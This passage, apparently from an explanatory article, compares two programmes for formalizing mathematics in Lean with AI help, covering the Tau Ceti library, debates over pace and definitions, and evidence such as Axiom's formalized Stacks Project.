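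Tau Ceti requires much more of its code than correctness. People decide what it should contain by writing plans, called roadmaps, and the code has to follow Mathlib's design decisions. Its organizers won't submit the code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may take parts of it and improve them. This seems the most realistic way for machine-written code to enter Mathlib, because the person who submits it has already chosen and understood it.

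Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library, including Lean Pool and the benchmark lean-eval, which is an early sign that people use it. Several of the packages come from people or organizations close to Lean's development, so they provide little evidence of outside demand.

### Formalize everything now?

Two larger programmes would extend this work to all or almost all of mathematics. Jared Duker Lichtman of Math, Inc. launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project on 8 September 2026 to translate "all known math into formal code", as Hales reports. Asher endorsed it three weeks later in his essay *Formalize everything, now!* The other programme comes from Avigad and colleagues, seven people who work on Lean and Mathlib. They support formalizing almost all mathematics but object to doing it as fast as possible.

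| | Mathematics Autoformalization Project, as Asher presents it | Avigad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | AI can build only on mathematics that is in formal code | People and AI need a library that helps them do new mathematics |
| Pace | Start now, on a very large scale | Most of mathematics within about three years, with standards from the beginning |
| Definitions | One canonical version of each concept | Follow libraries that people manage, especially Mathlib |
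| Organization | Universities, AI laboratories, philanthropists and governments | A nonprofit platform, with mathematicians in control of the tools |
| What to pay for first | Faster builds, search and automatic maintenance | Mathlib, Tau Ceti, roadmaps and similar open projects |

The programmes have more in common than their titles suggest. Under both, AI would write much of the code, which would be open and define each concept only once. Asher shares the critics' main complaint about the Fermat proof, that it would be hard for other projects to build on. To avoid duplicating background work, he proposes a coordinated project that would do it once.

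He argues that the work is urgent because AI systems now produce new results faster than people can read them. Each result needs a formal version of everything it depends on, so a delay affects every project that follows. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, roughly 770 times the length of the Fermat proof. That proof takes five and a half hours to compile on a 96-core machine. At the same rate, 10 billion lines would take almost six months, so Asher also calls for ways to divide the work among many machines.

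Avigad and colleagues think that a formal proof of a known theorem has little value if nobody uses it. They fear that a rushed project would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard to try again. But they praise some AI work, including OpenAI's result on unit distances, because it improved people's understanding and other mathematicians built on it.

*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists ten values for a formal library, which concern how people will use and maintain it. They include public review, general theorems, links to the existing literature and compatibility with every version of Lean and Mathlib. The tenth is not to merge bad code in the hope of fixing it later.

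A bad formalization doesn't necessarily prevent a good one. The sphere-packing team threw away the machine-written code and started again. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". The stronger argument is that students may lose interest in formalizing a theorem after a company announces that it is done, and funders may not pay for a second version. Tau Ceti takes this seriously enough to promise to delete material to make room for student projects, but it doesn't accept that a merely reusable version should stop others from writing a better one.

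The main practical disagreement is whether bad definitions can be fixed later with reasonable effort. Ilin and Nugent's study supports Avigad's side, since the agents couldn't fix their bad definitions even with an expert's review. Someone could repeat the study with a current model and a project that many others depend on. If agents could replace the bad definitions and repair everything that depends on them, starting quickly would be much less risky. The results from Lean Pool give Asher's side some support, because agents there have kept a growing archive working, though repairing code after an update is easier than redesigning it.

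The other important evidence is whether outsiders reuse the code. On 4 November 2026, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version, about 16 million lines long, of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The company presents it as a library that people and AI agents can import. Each Lean result links to the matching passage in the original text, one of the things Avigad's group asks for.

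A year or so should be enough to show how many independent projects import Axiom's library and whether they still work after several updates. A more controlled test would give the same agent several new theorems in algebraic geometry, once with Axiom's library and once with only Mathlib and Tau Ceti, and compare the cost and the amount of new background code. If Axiom's library saved a lot of work, that would favour formalizing everything now. If agents or mathematicians kept rebuilding the same definitions because the existing ones didn't fit, that would favour setting standards first.
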